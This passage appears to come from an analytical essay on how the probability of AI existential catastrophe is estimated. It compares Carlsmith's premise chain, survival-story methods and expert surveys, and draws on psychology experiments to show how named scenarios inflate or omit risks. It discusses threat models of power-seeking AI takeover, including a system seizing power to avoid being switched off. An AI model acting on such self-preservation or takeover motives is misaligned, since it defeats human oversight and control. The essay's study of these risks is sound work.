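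Bates concluded that the actual risk of AI catastrophe is almost ten times lower than most experts think. But the essay covers only an out-of-control AGI that disempowers humanity, and Bates also writes in it that AI could be bad for humanity in many other ways, such as one country using it to wage a genocidal war. When a critic raised this, Bates agreed that the risk of AI being invented and something bad following was "substantially higher than 1.6%", and that the conclusion should have specified a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control AGI.

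### Why a diffuse risk does not fit the chain

Somebody could presumably write six premises for gradual disempowerment, but the last would be difficult because the chain has to end in an event. Carlsmith defines existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, and he already has trouble with the word "open". He points out that a future can be open in the sense that nothing physically prevents it, just as it is open to him to jump out of a window, although he won't. In this sense, people who had gradually lost their influence might for centuries still be able to take it back. The catastrophe could be said to happen on the day they lose that ability, on the day they stop being at all likely to use it, or never, and each answer gives a different probability. Choosing one sharp threshold would make the question answerable, but Carlsmith warns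 that overly precise premises can artificially narrow the range of scenarios they cover.

The order of the steps is also a problem, because conditional probabilities only make sense if you know which premises come first. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, firms that grow rich from automation pay to influence the law, and friendlier laws let them automate more, so neither step comes first. You could avoid this by writing a separate premise for every firm, parliament and year, and the multiplication would still be valid, but nobody could supply the numbers. Carlsmith met the same obstacle. He says that futures in which civilisation struggles with repeated failures of powerful AI are hard to analyse in any detail "because so many actors, factors, and feedback loops are in play", and he gave one probability to the whole struggle.

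Then there is the matter of which cause to blame, which is easiest to see with made-up numbers. Suppose that there are three possible developments: machines do most paid work, AI companies capture the government, and machines produce most of the culture. Each has a 20% chance of happening, independently of the others. Society can cope with any one of them, but any two together end human influence for good. The probability of catastrophe is the chance of exactly two plus the chance of all three:

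3 × (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4%.

None of the three developments does lasting harm by itself, so a specialist in each could truthfully put its probability of causing a catastrophe alone at zero. Kasirzadeh observes that people use the word "risk" both for the cause of an unwanted event and for its probability. All three developments are risks in the first sense, even though none has any probability of causing a catastrophe alone.

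If somebody prevents one of the developments, catastrophe requires both of the others, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Prevention therefore cuts the risk from 10.4% to 4%, a reduction of 6.4 points. The reduction is the same for each of the three developments, and adding the three together gives 19.2 points, nearly twice the whole risk. In most of the catastrophic futures exactly two developments occur, and preventing either one would have been enough, so the sum counts those futures twice. It leaves out the futures with all three, because preventing one would still have left two. Giving each development a third of the total, about 3.5 points, would avoid the double counting, but anyone using that figure to decide what to work on would underestimate the benefit of preventing one by almost half.

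An analyst using Carlsmith's method on this example would probably pick the most convincing pair, such as automation and captured government, and multiply 20% by 20%. The result, 4%, is the correct probability for that pair but well under half of the total. Adding the probabilities of all three pairs gives 12%, which is too high because it counts the future with all three developments three times.

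If the developments reinforce one another, the gap widens. Suppose that widespread automation raises the chance of each of the other two from 20% to 40%. The total becomes

0.2 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) + 0.8 × (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.128 + 0.032 = 16%.

Preventing automation would now remove 12 of the 16 points, although automation alone is still harmless. An analyst who took the three 20% figures from separate reports and treated them as unrelated would miss this.

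The example also suggests that we can put a number on diffuse risks. Its total is well defined, and the confusion over shares affects only the breakdown by cause. In the example, however, I could simply stipulate that any two developments are enough.

In the real world nobody knows how many such changes a society can absorb, or which combinations are dangerous.

### Do long chains push the answer down?

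A well-known objection to Carlsmith's method is that it makes catastrophe look too unlikely even on the route it covers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his pessimism about AI, calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of Nate Silver, the American election forecaster, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each and arrived at about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

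A low estimate may have been reasonable in advance, since Trump surprised many people. Silver's mistake was in the later stages, where he should have asked how a candidate who had already won four stages would do in the fifth. He seems to have pictured the Trump of August 2015 instead. Even people who know to assume that the earlier stages went well find it hard to adjust their estimates enough. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a longer list of stages gives a lower answer, and they forget that some stages are optional, as the sixth was for Trump because he had won enough delegates to skip it.

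In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, applied this criticism to Carlsmith's report. He argued that people who try to look suitably uncertain will drift towards 50% at every step, so their estimate for a chain of n steps will drift towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares found the effect in his own estimates of catastrophe, which were 77% with a three-premise version of the argument and 69% with all six. He thought both were too low.

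Carlsmith had tried a shorter chain himself. With three premises he got 65% × 35% × 20%, or 4.6%, almost the same as with six. If using more premises had lowered his estimate, we would expect the shorter chain to give a higher figure. But he already knew the result of the longer calculation, and he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises, so the check proves little.

Bates's survey provides slightly better evidence, because respondents estimated the overall probability as well as the probability of each step. The direct answers averaged 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the steps. Among self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Breaking the question up therefore lowered the result by a fifth to a quarter, a much smaller effect than Soares feared. Some of that gap may also be legitimate, if people answering the direct question were thinking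 of routes to catastrophe that the steps leave out.

Multiplying the premises is valid if each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened, so the result depends on whether people can estimate probabilities that way. Carlsmith replied to Soares that arguments differ in how many separate things they require. Winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, for example, requires three unlikely events, and it would be silly not to multiply their probabilities. If a hidden factor links the steps, he thinks the analyst should name it and make it a premise. On the fifth premise, he conceded that a world that has already suffered a trillion dollars of damage from rogue AI may be worse at stopping it than he had assumed. A commenter on the draft added that good forecasters often break questions up this way because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic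 events.

Soares also objected that Carlsmith had made catastrophe depend on many things going wrong, and survival on any one of them going right. He reversed this with an example in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers approach it seriously and competently. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put survival at 22.5%. Carlsmith answered that people might well survive without all three. That is true, but critics make the same kind of objection to his estimate, that catastrophe could happen without all of his premises holding.

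*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, in which a person lists many alternative routes to an outcome, slightly overestimates each, and can reach a total that is far too high. Ten separate routes with a true probability of 1% each come to 10%, but an estimator who gives each of them 3% will get 30%. Anyone making the case for diffuse risks has more reason to worry about this than Carlsmith does, because it is easy to list many routes to a harm with many causes.

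Carlsmith and Soares were arguing about the same kind of catastrophe. When Carlsmith asked which scenarios the premises left out, Soares mostly mentioned people deploying a dangerous system by accident, plus a general category of weird surprises. Carlsmith suggested "cases where alignment is easy but we mess up anyway". That was the closest either came to gradual disempowerment, and neither developed the idea.

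### Counting the ways to survive

A list of routes to catastrophe may leave some out. One remedy is to list the routes to safety instead and treat everything else as catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four routes to safety. Science may fail to produce extremely powerful AI, humanity may ban it, its goals may keep it from destroying us, or we may reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Catastrophe requires all four to fail, so its probability is the product of the probabilities that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each route has a 50% chance of succeeding when the earlier ones fail, the probability of catastrophe is 6.25%. It falls to 0.01% if each chance is 90% and rises to about 66% if each is 10%. They regard the assumptions behind the 0.01% figure as unreasonably optimistic and conclude that the risk is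 at least about 5%.

In principle, this should include diffuse risks that nobody has described, since any future outside the four survival stories counts as doom. In practice, it depends on what people have in mind when they judge the stories. If every AI did what its owner wanted but people still lost all influence through competition between owners, an estimator thinking about hostile machines would count that future as survival, because the AI systems had acceptable goals. This would lower the estimate of doom when it should raise it.

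Cappelen and his co-authors count as doom extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude "mere loss of control", in which AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Their definition therefore covers some versions of gradual disempowerment but not the more comfortable ones.

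The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that the method errs in the other direction, because it will overlook some ways humanity could survive and so make doom look too likely. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them misaligned, in which none can seize power because the others would stop it. Humanity survives there even though AI progress has not plateaued and humans may not be overseeing any of the systems. Cappelen and his co-authors would call this a kind of oversight, but Dung replies that it matters whether estimators actually thought of it when they chose their number.

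Dung also rejects the obvious fix of adding a category for "other survival stories", because he thinks you can't estimate the probability of a category without a concrete idea of what might be in it. The same objection would apply to the catch-all categories in which Ord placed much of his risk. Dung prefers to use both methods, taking a lower bound from Carlsmith's kind of argument and an upper bound from survival stories. If the lower bound exceeded the upper, at least one would have to be wrong.

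His lower bound is more reliable than his upper bound. If its probabilities are right, a chain that covers one route can't exceed the total. The survival method gives an upper bound only if people judge the four named stories correctly, and an estimator who counts gradual disempowerment as survival will get a figure that is too low. Guesses near 50% also lower the figure, as they do in Carlsmith's chain. The 6.25% above is four guesses of 50% multiplied together. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, similarly concludes that a person with no view about which safeguards will work should put the probability of doom higher than it first appears, because of how the safeguards depend on one another. He adds that any such estimate is uncertain because the list of possible outcomes may be incomplete.

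Dung says an author could try to make an argument for doom general enough to cover every route, but it would become less concrete and more intricate, and probably harder to put numbers on. He suggests working through many concrete stories instead and adding up their probabilities. The total would then cover more routes, but the ones that nobody can make concrete would be added last.

### Hard-to-analyse risks and the estimates that stay high

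There is also reason to expect vague dangers to get higher estimates than clear ones. Garfinkel (2022), in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, observes that people who study existential risk worry most about the dangers that are hardest to analyse. He thinks we should expect this even if everyone is reasoning well.

Suppose you first hear about some danger and think there is a 10% chance that it would lead to existential catastrophe by default. If you could study it until everything was clear, you would expect to end up near 0% nine times out of ten and near 100% the other time. On average your estimate stays at 10%, but most of the dangers you can study will end up looking minor, while those you can't will stay at 10%. Climate scientists have tested models, historical records and precise concepts such as temperature, whereas researchers on misaligned AI have abstract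 arguments and loose analogies. For this reason, Garfinkel thinks it is rational to keep worrying about AI while expecting that better-informed people will probably look back and find the worry excessive.

A commenter objected to the 10% starting figure, arguing that so many things seem at first like they might be huge threats that the estimates for perhaps 99% of them would later fall to about 1%. That would make the right starting figure roughly 2%. Garfinkel replied that he meant only the few most plausible dangers, such as nuclear war, pandemics, misaligned AI and, for someone in the 1960s or 1970s, overpopulation. He would start below 1% for something like the collapse of honeybee populations.

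Garfinkel's argument favours risks that are hard to analyse, whether or not they are diffuse, because no evidence should arrive to bring their estimates down. Asteroid impacts and AI takeover are both crisp scenarios, but scientists understand only asteroid impacts well. Climate change and the gradual loss of human influence are both diffuse, but climate change is comparatively well understood, while hardly anything is more difficult to analyse than gradual disempowerment. The argument would therefore put gradual disempowerment alongside takeover and above climate change, if all three started at the same level.

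Gradual risks may well not start with a high estimate, because people start a risk at 10% only if it sounds grave when they first hear of it. "AI systems overthrow humanity" sounds grave at once. "People slowly come to matter less to their economies" sounds like a labour policy issue, and a listener might reasonably start it at 1%. Garfinkel says that he starts from a low figure and needs arguments to raise it. Without evidence to change them, both high and low estimates will stay near where they started.

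A diffuse risk can also come to seem less likely as people study its parts. Economists may study unemployment and political scientists lobbying, and each group may sensibly conclude that its subject won't destroy humanity. In the example with three developments, all of these conclusions would be correct and the total risk would still be 10.4%. People who treated them as evidence about the total would gain the clarity that Garfinkel describes, but it would mislead them.

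Another reply to Garfinkel would give diffuse risks more weight. Its writer argued that expecting AI to become more powerful than humans is reason enough to worry, whatever one thinks of the detailed arguments, and that even a starting figure of 50% for existential catastrophe might not be unreasonable. Someone who reasons this way estimates the probability of catastrophe before specifying how it would happen, so the estimate already includes gradual disempowerment. But it depends almost entirely on the starting figure, and reasonable people choose very different ones.

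### What the arithmetic can settle

As the formula for P(E) showed earlier, the probability of catastrophe by one route is lower than the total unless all the other routes are impossible. This holds without any assumption about psychology. Carlsmith did nothing wrong in choosing the route he thought most worth examining, but it is a mistake to quote the product of his premises' probabilities as the total risk from AI.

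The arithmetic alone doesn't show whether the estimate for the chosen route is too high or too low, because that depends on the mistakes people make when they choose the inputs. The only route with an estimate may even be underestimated. Suppose the true probabilities were 15% for takeover and 5% for gradual disempowerment, but the only published figure was 5% for takeover. That figure would be a third of the true one, yet takeover would make up all of the published risk, when it should make up three quarters of the total. People reading it would worry too little about AI and give takeover too large a share of that worry.

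## Experiments on stories and judged probability

Psychologists have studied how people estimate probabilities, and the mistakes they make, since the early 1970s. Their classic experiments concern subjects like letters of the alphabet, elections and cars that won't start, and most of the participants were students. But several compare a detailed account of an event with a bare one, which is the comparison needed to test the inflation claim.

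### Judging by what comes to mind

In *Availability*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, such as K, appears more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All five are more common in third place, but 105 participants chose first place for most of the letters, and the median estimate was that each letter was twice as common there. Words that start with K come to mind more easily than words with K in third place, like "make", and people seem to have taken this ease as a sign of frequency. In another study, participants heard a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 who judged whether the list had more men or women, 80 chose the sex with the more famous names, although it was the smaller group.

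An AI catastrophe would be a one-off event. Tversky and Kahneman conjectured that people judge such events by trying to construct a story leading from the present to the event. They judge the event likely if a convincing story comes to mind and very unlikely if none does. Tversky and Kahneman thought people find it extremely hard to imagine several factors changing and affecting one another, so they tend to consider only the simplest stories. A compelling story can also make it harder to think of others. If this is right, someone who can easily picture an AI takeover may overlook gradual disempowerment without ever judging it unlikely.

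One of their experiments comes closer to testing this. They asked 118 people how many different committees of a given size a group of ten could form. There are 45 committees of two and 45 of eight, because choosing eight members is the same as choosing two to leave out. Yet people's estimates fell as the committees got larger. Any two committees of eight share at least six members, so they are hard to tell apart. The combinations of causes that could lead to gradual disempowerment overlap in a similar way, and people may for the same reason underestimate how many there are.

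In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates, before the 1976 US presidential election, to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. A second experiment, about a university football team's coming season, gave a similar result. The students already knew that either candidate could win, so imagining it taught them nothing new. Their shift is therefore harder to defend than that of someone who raises an estimate of catastrophe after hearing about an unfamiliar way it could happen.

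In the experiments reported in *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* (2004), mock jurors similarly gave more weight to a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

Trying to imagine something can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on their campus. When its symptoms were concrete, such as headaches and muscle aches, students who imagined having it thought they were more likely to catch it. When the symptoms were vague, such as a sense of disorientation and an inflamed liver, students who tried to imagine having it thought they were less likely to catch it, apparently because it was hard to picture. Gradual disempowerment, as researchers usually describe it, is more like the illness with vague symptoms.

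The most familiar evidence about real dangers comes from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, estimated how many people die each year in the United States from each of 41 causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that participants overestimated dramatic causes and underestimated unspectacular ones that kill one person at a time. On average, they estimated about 5,600 deaths a year from homicide and 1,500 from diabetes, when the true figures were about 18,900 for homicide and 39,000 for diabetes.

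Newspaper coverage may be part of the reason. The two papers researchers examined ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Participants' estimates closely followed the number of deaths reported in the papers, even after the researchers controlled for the actual frequency of each cause. But Slovic and colleagues caution that newspapers might also cover what readers already consider important.

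Two causes of death don't fit a simple preference for sudden events. Cancer as a whole was among the most overestimated, compared with others that were about as common, and lightning was among the most underestimated. Cancer is slow and has many causes, but people fear it and talk about it. How much people discuss a danger may therefore matter more than how quickly it kills.

### Adding a cause

A story can improve estimates by reminding people of real possibilities, but adding another event to a scenario cannot make it more likely. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports an experiment at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982 with 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability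 that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric means were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone is called a *conjunction error*.

In 1983, the same researchers asked 245 students to estimate probabilities. The average estimate was 2.2% for a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1% for an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. In another comparison, the estimate was 0.22% for a 30% fall in US oil consumption, and 0.36% for the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

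Adding a cause multiplied the estimates by about 3.4, 1.4 and 1.6. A bias of this size would matter for a headline figure but would be hard to detect in published estimates with margins of error as wide as Ord's.

The Istanbul result has a more charitable explanation, because each forecaster answered only one version of the question. Someone who hadn't thought of Poland could learn from the longer version how relations might plausibly collapse, and reasonably give a higher figure than someone who saw only the shorter one. The mistake would then be in the estimate for the suspension alone, which was too low because forecasters hadn't imagined how it might happen. If p(doom) estimates have the same fault, the remedy is to raise the total rather than lower the figure for takeover.

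Forgetfulness can't explain every conjunction error, however. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 undergraduates whether Mr F., picked at random from a health survey of men, was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second option can't be more probable, yet 58% chose it. Students surely didn't need reminding that older men have more heart attacks. When the second option instead combined Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated Mr G., only 29% made the error. The connection between age and heart attacks evidently made the combination more convincing.

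Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it more natural to ask how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. The first probability is higher, and it raises their estimate of the second. Someone thinking about AI could make the same mistake by picturing a system that already seeks power, judging that it would probably succeed, and letting this raise their estimate for the whole scenario. Carlsmith's method guards against this, but an off-the-cuff headline figure in an interview has no such safeguard.

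Motives can also make an event seem more likely. The researchers told 171 students about Mr P., a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and asked them to rank what the police might conclude. In one group, 23% ranked the possibility that he had killed an employee as more likely than that he was a drug addict. When the possibility was that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% of another group did. The motive ruled out murders for revenge or in self-defence, so it should have lowered the probability. The effect tends to appear when the motive is reasonable, fairly likely in itself and not one that people would think of unprompted.

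Stories about AI takeover often include a motive of this kind. For example, a system might seize power so that people can't switch it off. Gradual disempowerment as a whole has no culprit and therefore no motive, but most of its steps have motives, as when firms automate to save money or lobby to protect their profits.

Tversky and Kahneman argued that people who use scenarios to judge probability will favour outcomes reached through a sequence of likely steps, such as the success of a plan. They will tend to neglect equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. This closely matches the complaint about AI estimates, with takeover as the first kind of outcome and gradual disempowerment as the second. But a takeover is also a plan that could fail in many ways, so the same bias might lead people to underestimate the chance that humanity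 would stop it.

The wording of a question also affects the error. *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* (Collins) describes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that researchers can make many such biases disappear by asking about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's study partly supports him. They asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks. The second figure was higher in 65% of students' answers, but in only about a quarter when the questions asked how many men out of 100. An interviewer could similarly ask an AI researcher to imagine 100 futures and say how many contain a takeover, how many contain gradual disempowerment and how many end badly in any way.

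### What happens to "other"

The closest test of how people judge the probability of a danger that nobody names is an experiment on cars. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a chart of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked them to estimate how many of 100 imagined delayed trips were due to each reason. Some participants saw a full chart, which named six problems, such as the battery and the fuel system, and ended with "all other problems". Others saw a chart with only three of the named problems and the same catch-all category. All participants read that the named problems probably didn't cover every possibility.

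If people who saw the shortened chart had allowed for what was missing, their share for "other" would have equalled the full-chart share for "other" plus the shares for the three missing problems. Slovic and colleagues give these results, which include a repeat of the experiment with professional mechanics:

| Participants | "Other", full chart | "Other", shortened chart | What it should have been |
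|---|---|---|---|
| Students, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first row, the missing problems accounted for 39 percentage points, but "other" rose by only 6.2 points. Most of the missing share went to the problems still on the chart, such as the battery, which rose from 26% to 43%. The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues considered them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. The mechanics did a little better than that, since about 41% of the missing share went to "other" in their estimates, compared with 16% for students who saw the same chart. But only 13 mechanics saw the full chart and 16 the shortened one, so the comparison is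 rough.

In a second study, people who saw a shortened chart also gave a lower overall probability that the car would fail to start. Omitting a danger can therefore lower the estimated total risk as well as distort each cause's share of it.

This is good evidence for the omission claim, because an estimator who names only takeover is much like someone given a chart that omits the ignition. It also suggests that an "other" category isn't enough to make up for what the named scenarios leave out. Some estimators, such as Ord and Christiano, assign more probability to unnamed dangers than the students assigned to unnamed causes. Nobody can say how much is enough for AI, whereas the students' answers for the full chart provided a standard for the shortened one.

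*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people give "other" too little probability: the missing causes don't come to mind, people are unsure which category a cause belongs in, or they trust that whoever drew the chart included everything important. The results suggested that the first is a broad problem and that the second adds to it when the categories are unclear. They didn't support the third. The first two problems probably both affect estimates of AI risk, where estimators disagree about whether rule by a small elite that controls AI belongs with takeover, gradual disempowerment or neither.

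Slovic and colleagues also listed ways in which experts overlook routes to disaster, including being slow to notice long-term, cumulative effects. People had long recognised that coal power kills miners in accidents, but scientists were slow to discover that acid rain was damaging ecosystems.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler proposed an explanation of these effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They assumed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different figures. Each description A has a *support*, written s(A), which measures how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The probability that A rather than B is true is then

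P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If a description names its parts, such as "cancer, heart disease or any other natural cause", its support is the sum of the support for each part. A broad description that doesn't name them, such as "natural causes", has at most that much support and usually less. Naming the parts is called *unpacking*. It can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten and make those they remembered more prominent.

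Suppose that for some person "no AI catastrophe" has a support of 90 and "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 10. The probability of catastrophe is 10/100, or 10%. Now ask the same person about "an AI takeover or some other AI catastrophe", and suppose that the takeover has a support of 8 and the unnamed remainder 5. The probability rises to

(8 + 5) / (8 + 5 + 90) ≈ 12.6%.

Then unpack the remainder into gradual disempowerment, with a support of 5, and any other AI catastrophe, with a support of 4. The probability becomes

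(8 + 5 + 4) / (8 + 5 + 4 + 90) ≈ 15.9%.

The person has learned nothing new about the world, and the support for takeover hasn't changed. But takeover's share of the total has fallen from 62% to 47%, because part of the unnamed remainder now has a name. The example therefore illustrates a version of the omission claim, that naming only takeover makes the total too small and takeover's share too large. We can't use the theory to tell whether 10% or 15.9% is closer to the truth, because it describes judgements, not the events themselves.

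Unpacking can also lower the judged probability of catastrophe. If someone lists ways to avoid catastrophe, such as a ban, a technical solution or a halt in progress, and this raises the support for "no AI catastrophe" from 90 to 120, the probability of catastrophe falls from 10% to 10/130, or 7.7%. The four survival stories of Cappelen and his co-authors might have this effect on readers. A discussion will tend to raise p(doom) if it describes only disasters in detail, and lower it if it describes only safeguards.

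Naming the parts of a category usually raises its judged probability, but Sloman and co-authors (2004) found an exception. Naming typical examples of fatal diseases, such as heart disease and cancer, made little difference to people's judgements, while naming less typical ones, such as pneumonia and cirrhosis, lowered them. Apparently, people already think of typical examples when they hear a broad description, and less typical examples draw their attention to weaker possibilities.

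Anyone who wants to draw attention to a diffuse risk may make it seem less likely by giving an example. Estimators might well give a lower probability to "people lose control of their future, for example because culture drifts away from human interests" than to "people lose control of their future" alone. If an example of gradual disempowerment sounds strange, they may judge the example instead of the risk.

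### Equal shares

The number of categories people are given also affects their probability estimates. Fox and Clemen (2005) ran five studies in which people divided probability among categories, and found that their answers were biased towards equal shares. They suggested that people start by treating all the categories as equally likely and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis, whose field includes asking people for probabilities, showed it.

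A drift towards equal shares can't fully explain the car results. The shortened chart had four categories, so equal shares would be 25% each. If the students had started from the correct 46.8% for "other" and drifted towards 25%, their answer would have fallen between the two, but they gave 14%. They must also have overlooked some of the problems missing from the chart.

The drift towards equal shares makes it harder to interpret a test that seemed promising earlier, asking people directly about diffuse risks to see whether their estimates rise. Equal shares are 50% each with two boxes, "takeover" and "everything else", but about 17% each with six, as in one survey of researchers who study AI risk. Giving gradual disempowerment its own box would therefore probably raise its estimate even if nobody had changed their mind about it. To measure how much of the rise comes from adding a box, an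 experimenter could give another group a box for a risk that hardly anyone takes seriously and check whether that estimate rises as much.

The same drift could make takeover look too unlikely. A researcher who thinks takeover accounts for 80% of the danger will give a lower figure on a form with five other boxes.

### Experts who imagine too many futures

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected political forecasts from experts over many years, found a similar problem among specialists. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking them to work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan, dividing broad possibilities into more specific ones. Afterwards, their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. Each scenario had become more convincing as they thought about it, and they hadn't lowered the probabilities of the others to compensate.

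The experts most prone to this were those Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and readily consider other points of view. He contrasted them with hedgehogs, who interpret events through one big idea. Foxes were the better forecasters overall. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that foxes who met a surprising result changed their minds by about 59% as much as they should have, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, says the drawback of the foxes' open-mindedness is that they are prone to confusion, giving alternatives probabilities that add up to more than one.

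The result is relevant to AI because people who estimate existential risks spend much of their time elaborating unusual scenarios, and many would probably count as foxes. It doesn't imply that they give takeover too much weight compared with gradual disempowerment. An expert who had worked through both in detail might overestimate both, and arrive at a p(doom) that was too high but divided between the two risks in roughly the right proportions.

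Checking that the figures add up is a partial remedy. Training for participants in a later forecasting tournament included this rule, along with exploring assumptions and considering best and worst cases. According to Collins, in *Better forecasting*, the training took less than an hour a year and is a rare example of training that helps people overcome their biases. An estimate that gives only a probability of takeover can't be checked this way. Ord's table can, and rounding and overlap between the risks could account for the small gap between his total and the sum of his entries. His figures may contain other errors, but they show little sign of the problem that Tetlock found.

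### From car engines to AI

It isn't clear how well these results apply to estimates of AI catastrophe. Most participants were lay people making quick judgements about familiar things, and the forecasts reached only a year or so ahead. Carroll's students gave their estimates soon after imagining the election. AI researchers have had years to consider the arguments and hear objections, so one more story may have little effect on them. But someone who has worked on AI takeover for a decade has imagined it far more often than any student imagined a Carter victory. Expertise reduced the biases in some studies, but the mechanics, the professional analysts in Istanbul and the decision analysts still showed them.

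Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran more direct experiments on AI in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments, 10,800 people read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present effects on society or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is some evidence against the idea that a vivid danger crowds out the others. But Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, not probability, and harms like biased decisions by today's systems are much easier to picture than a gradual loss of influence.

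Telling a story about gradual disempowerment could raise its judged probability more than telling one about takeover would. Tversky and Kahneman speculated that mentioning an oil price rise had a fairly small effect because people who imagine a large drop in oil consumption think of high prices anyway. Similarly, one more description of a hostile AI may add little to what people already imagine when they hear "AI catastrophe". A convincing account of firms automating, lobbying and automating further would give many readers a cause they hadn't considered, and Mr P.'s crime seemed more likely when people were given a motive they hadn't considered.

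Critch's 50% for industrial dehumanisation fits this possibility, because he presents a diffuse risk as a clear scenario. But the figure covers only that story, and other combinations of causes that could leave people powerless need their own estimate. Critch is also a poor test of whether the story produced the number, because he had worried about the danger for years before he published it.

A better test would divide experienced forecasters into four groups. Two groups would estimate the probability of takeover, one after reading a single sentence and the other after reading a detailed story, and two would do the same for gradual disempowerment. The stories would need to be equally long and equally well written, and every group would also estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by any route. If detail raised the estimate for takeover more than that for gradual disempowerment,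 stories would be shifting estimates towards takeover. If it raised both equally, the present imbalance might arise because writers have told one story far more often than the other.

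## Expert surveys: how the question changes which risks appear

A large survey of AI researchers comes closest to that experiment, because its organisers gave randomly chosen respondents different wordings of the same question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues. The answers date from October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, ran it again in 2024, but at the end of October 2025 she still described those results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

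### A narrower question with a higher answer

Each respondent gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The three versions of the question differed in the cause they named and whether they set a time limit. Grace and colleagues had also used two of them in 2022.

| Cause of the catastrophe | 2022 mean (median) | 2023 mean (median) | Respondents in 2023 |
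|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 15.7% (5%) | 16.2% (5%) | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 20.5% (10%) | 19.4% (10%) | 661 |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | not asked | 14.4% (5%) | 655 |

In 2023, the mean answer to the question about control was 3.2 percentage points higher than the mean answer to the broad question. It should have been no higher, because if people fail to control advanced AI and this destroys humanity, then AI advances have destroyed humanity. Anyone who thinks AI could also destroy humanity in some other way, such as a war fought with weapons that obey their operators, should give a lower answer to the question about control.

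Chance is an unlikely explanation. The standard error of a mean measures how much it would vary from one random sample to the next, and it equals the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of their number. The standard deviations were 23 points for the broad question and 26 for the question about control, so the standard error of the gap is

√(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) ≈ 1.2 points.

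The gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, and sampling alone would produce one this large less than once in a hundred surveys. The 2022 gap was in the same direction, at 4.8 points, but with only 149 and 162 respondents its standard error was about 2.7 points, so that result would be unconvincing by itself.

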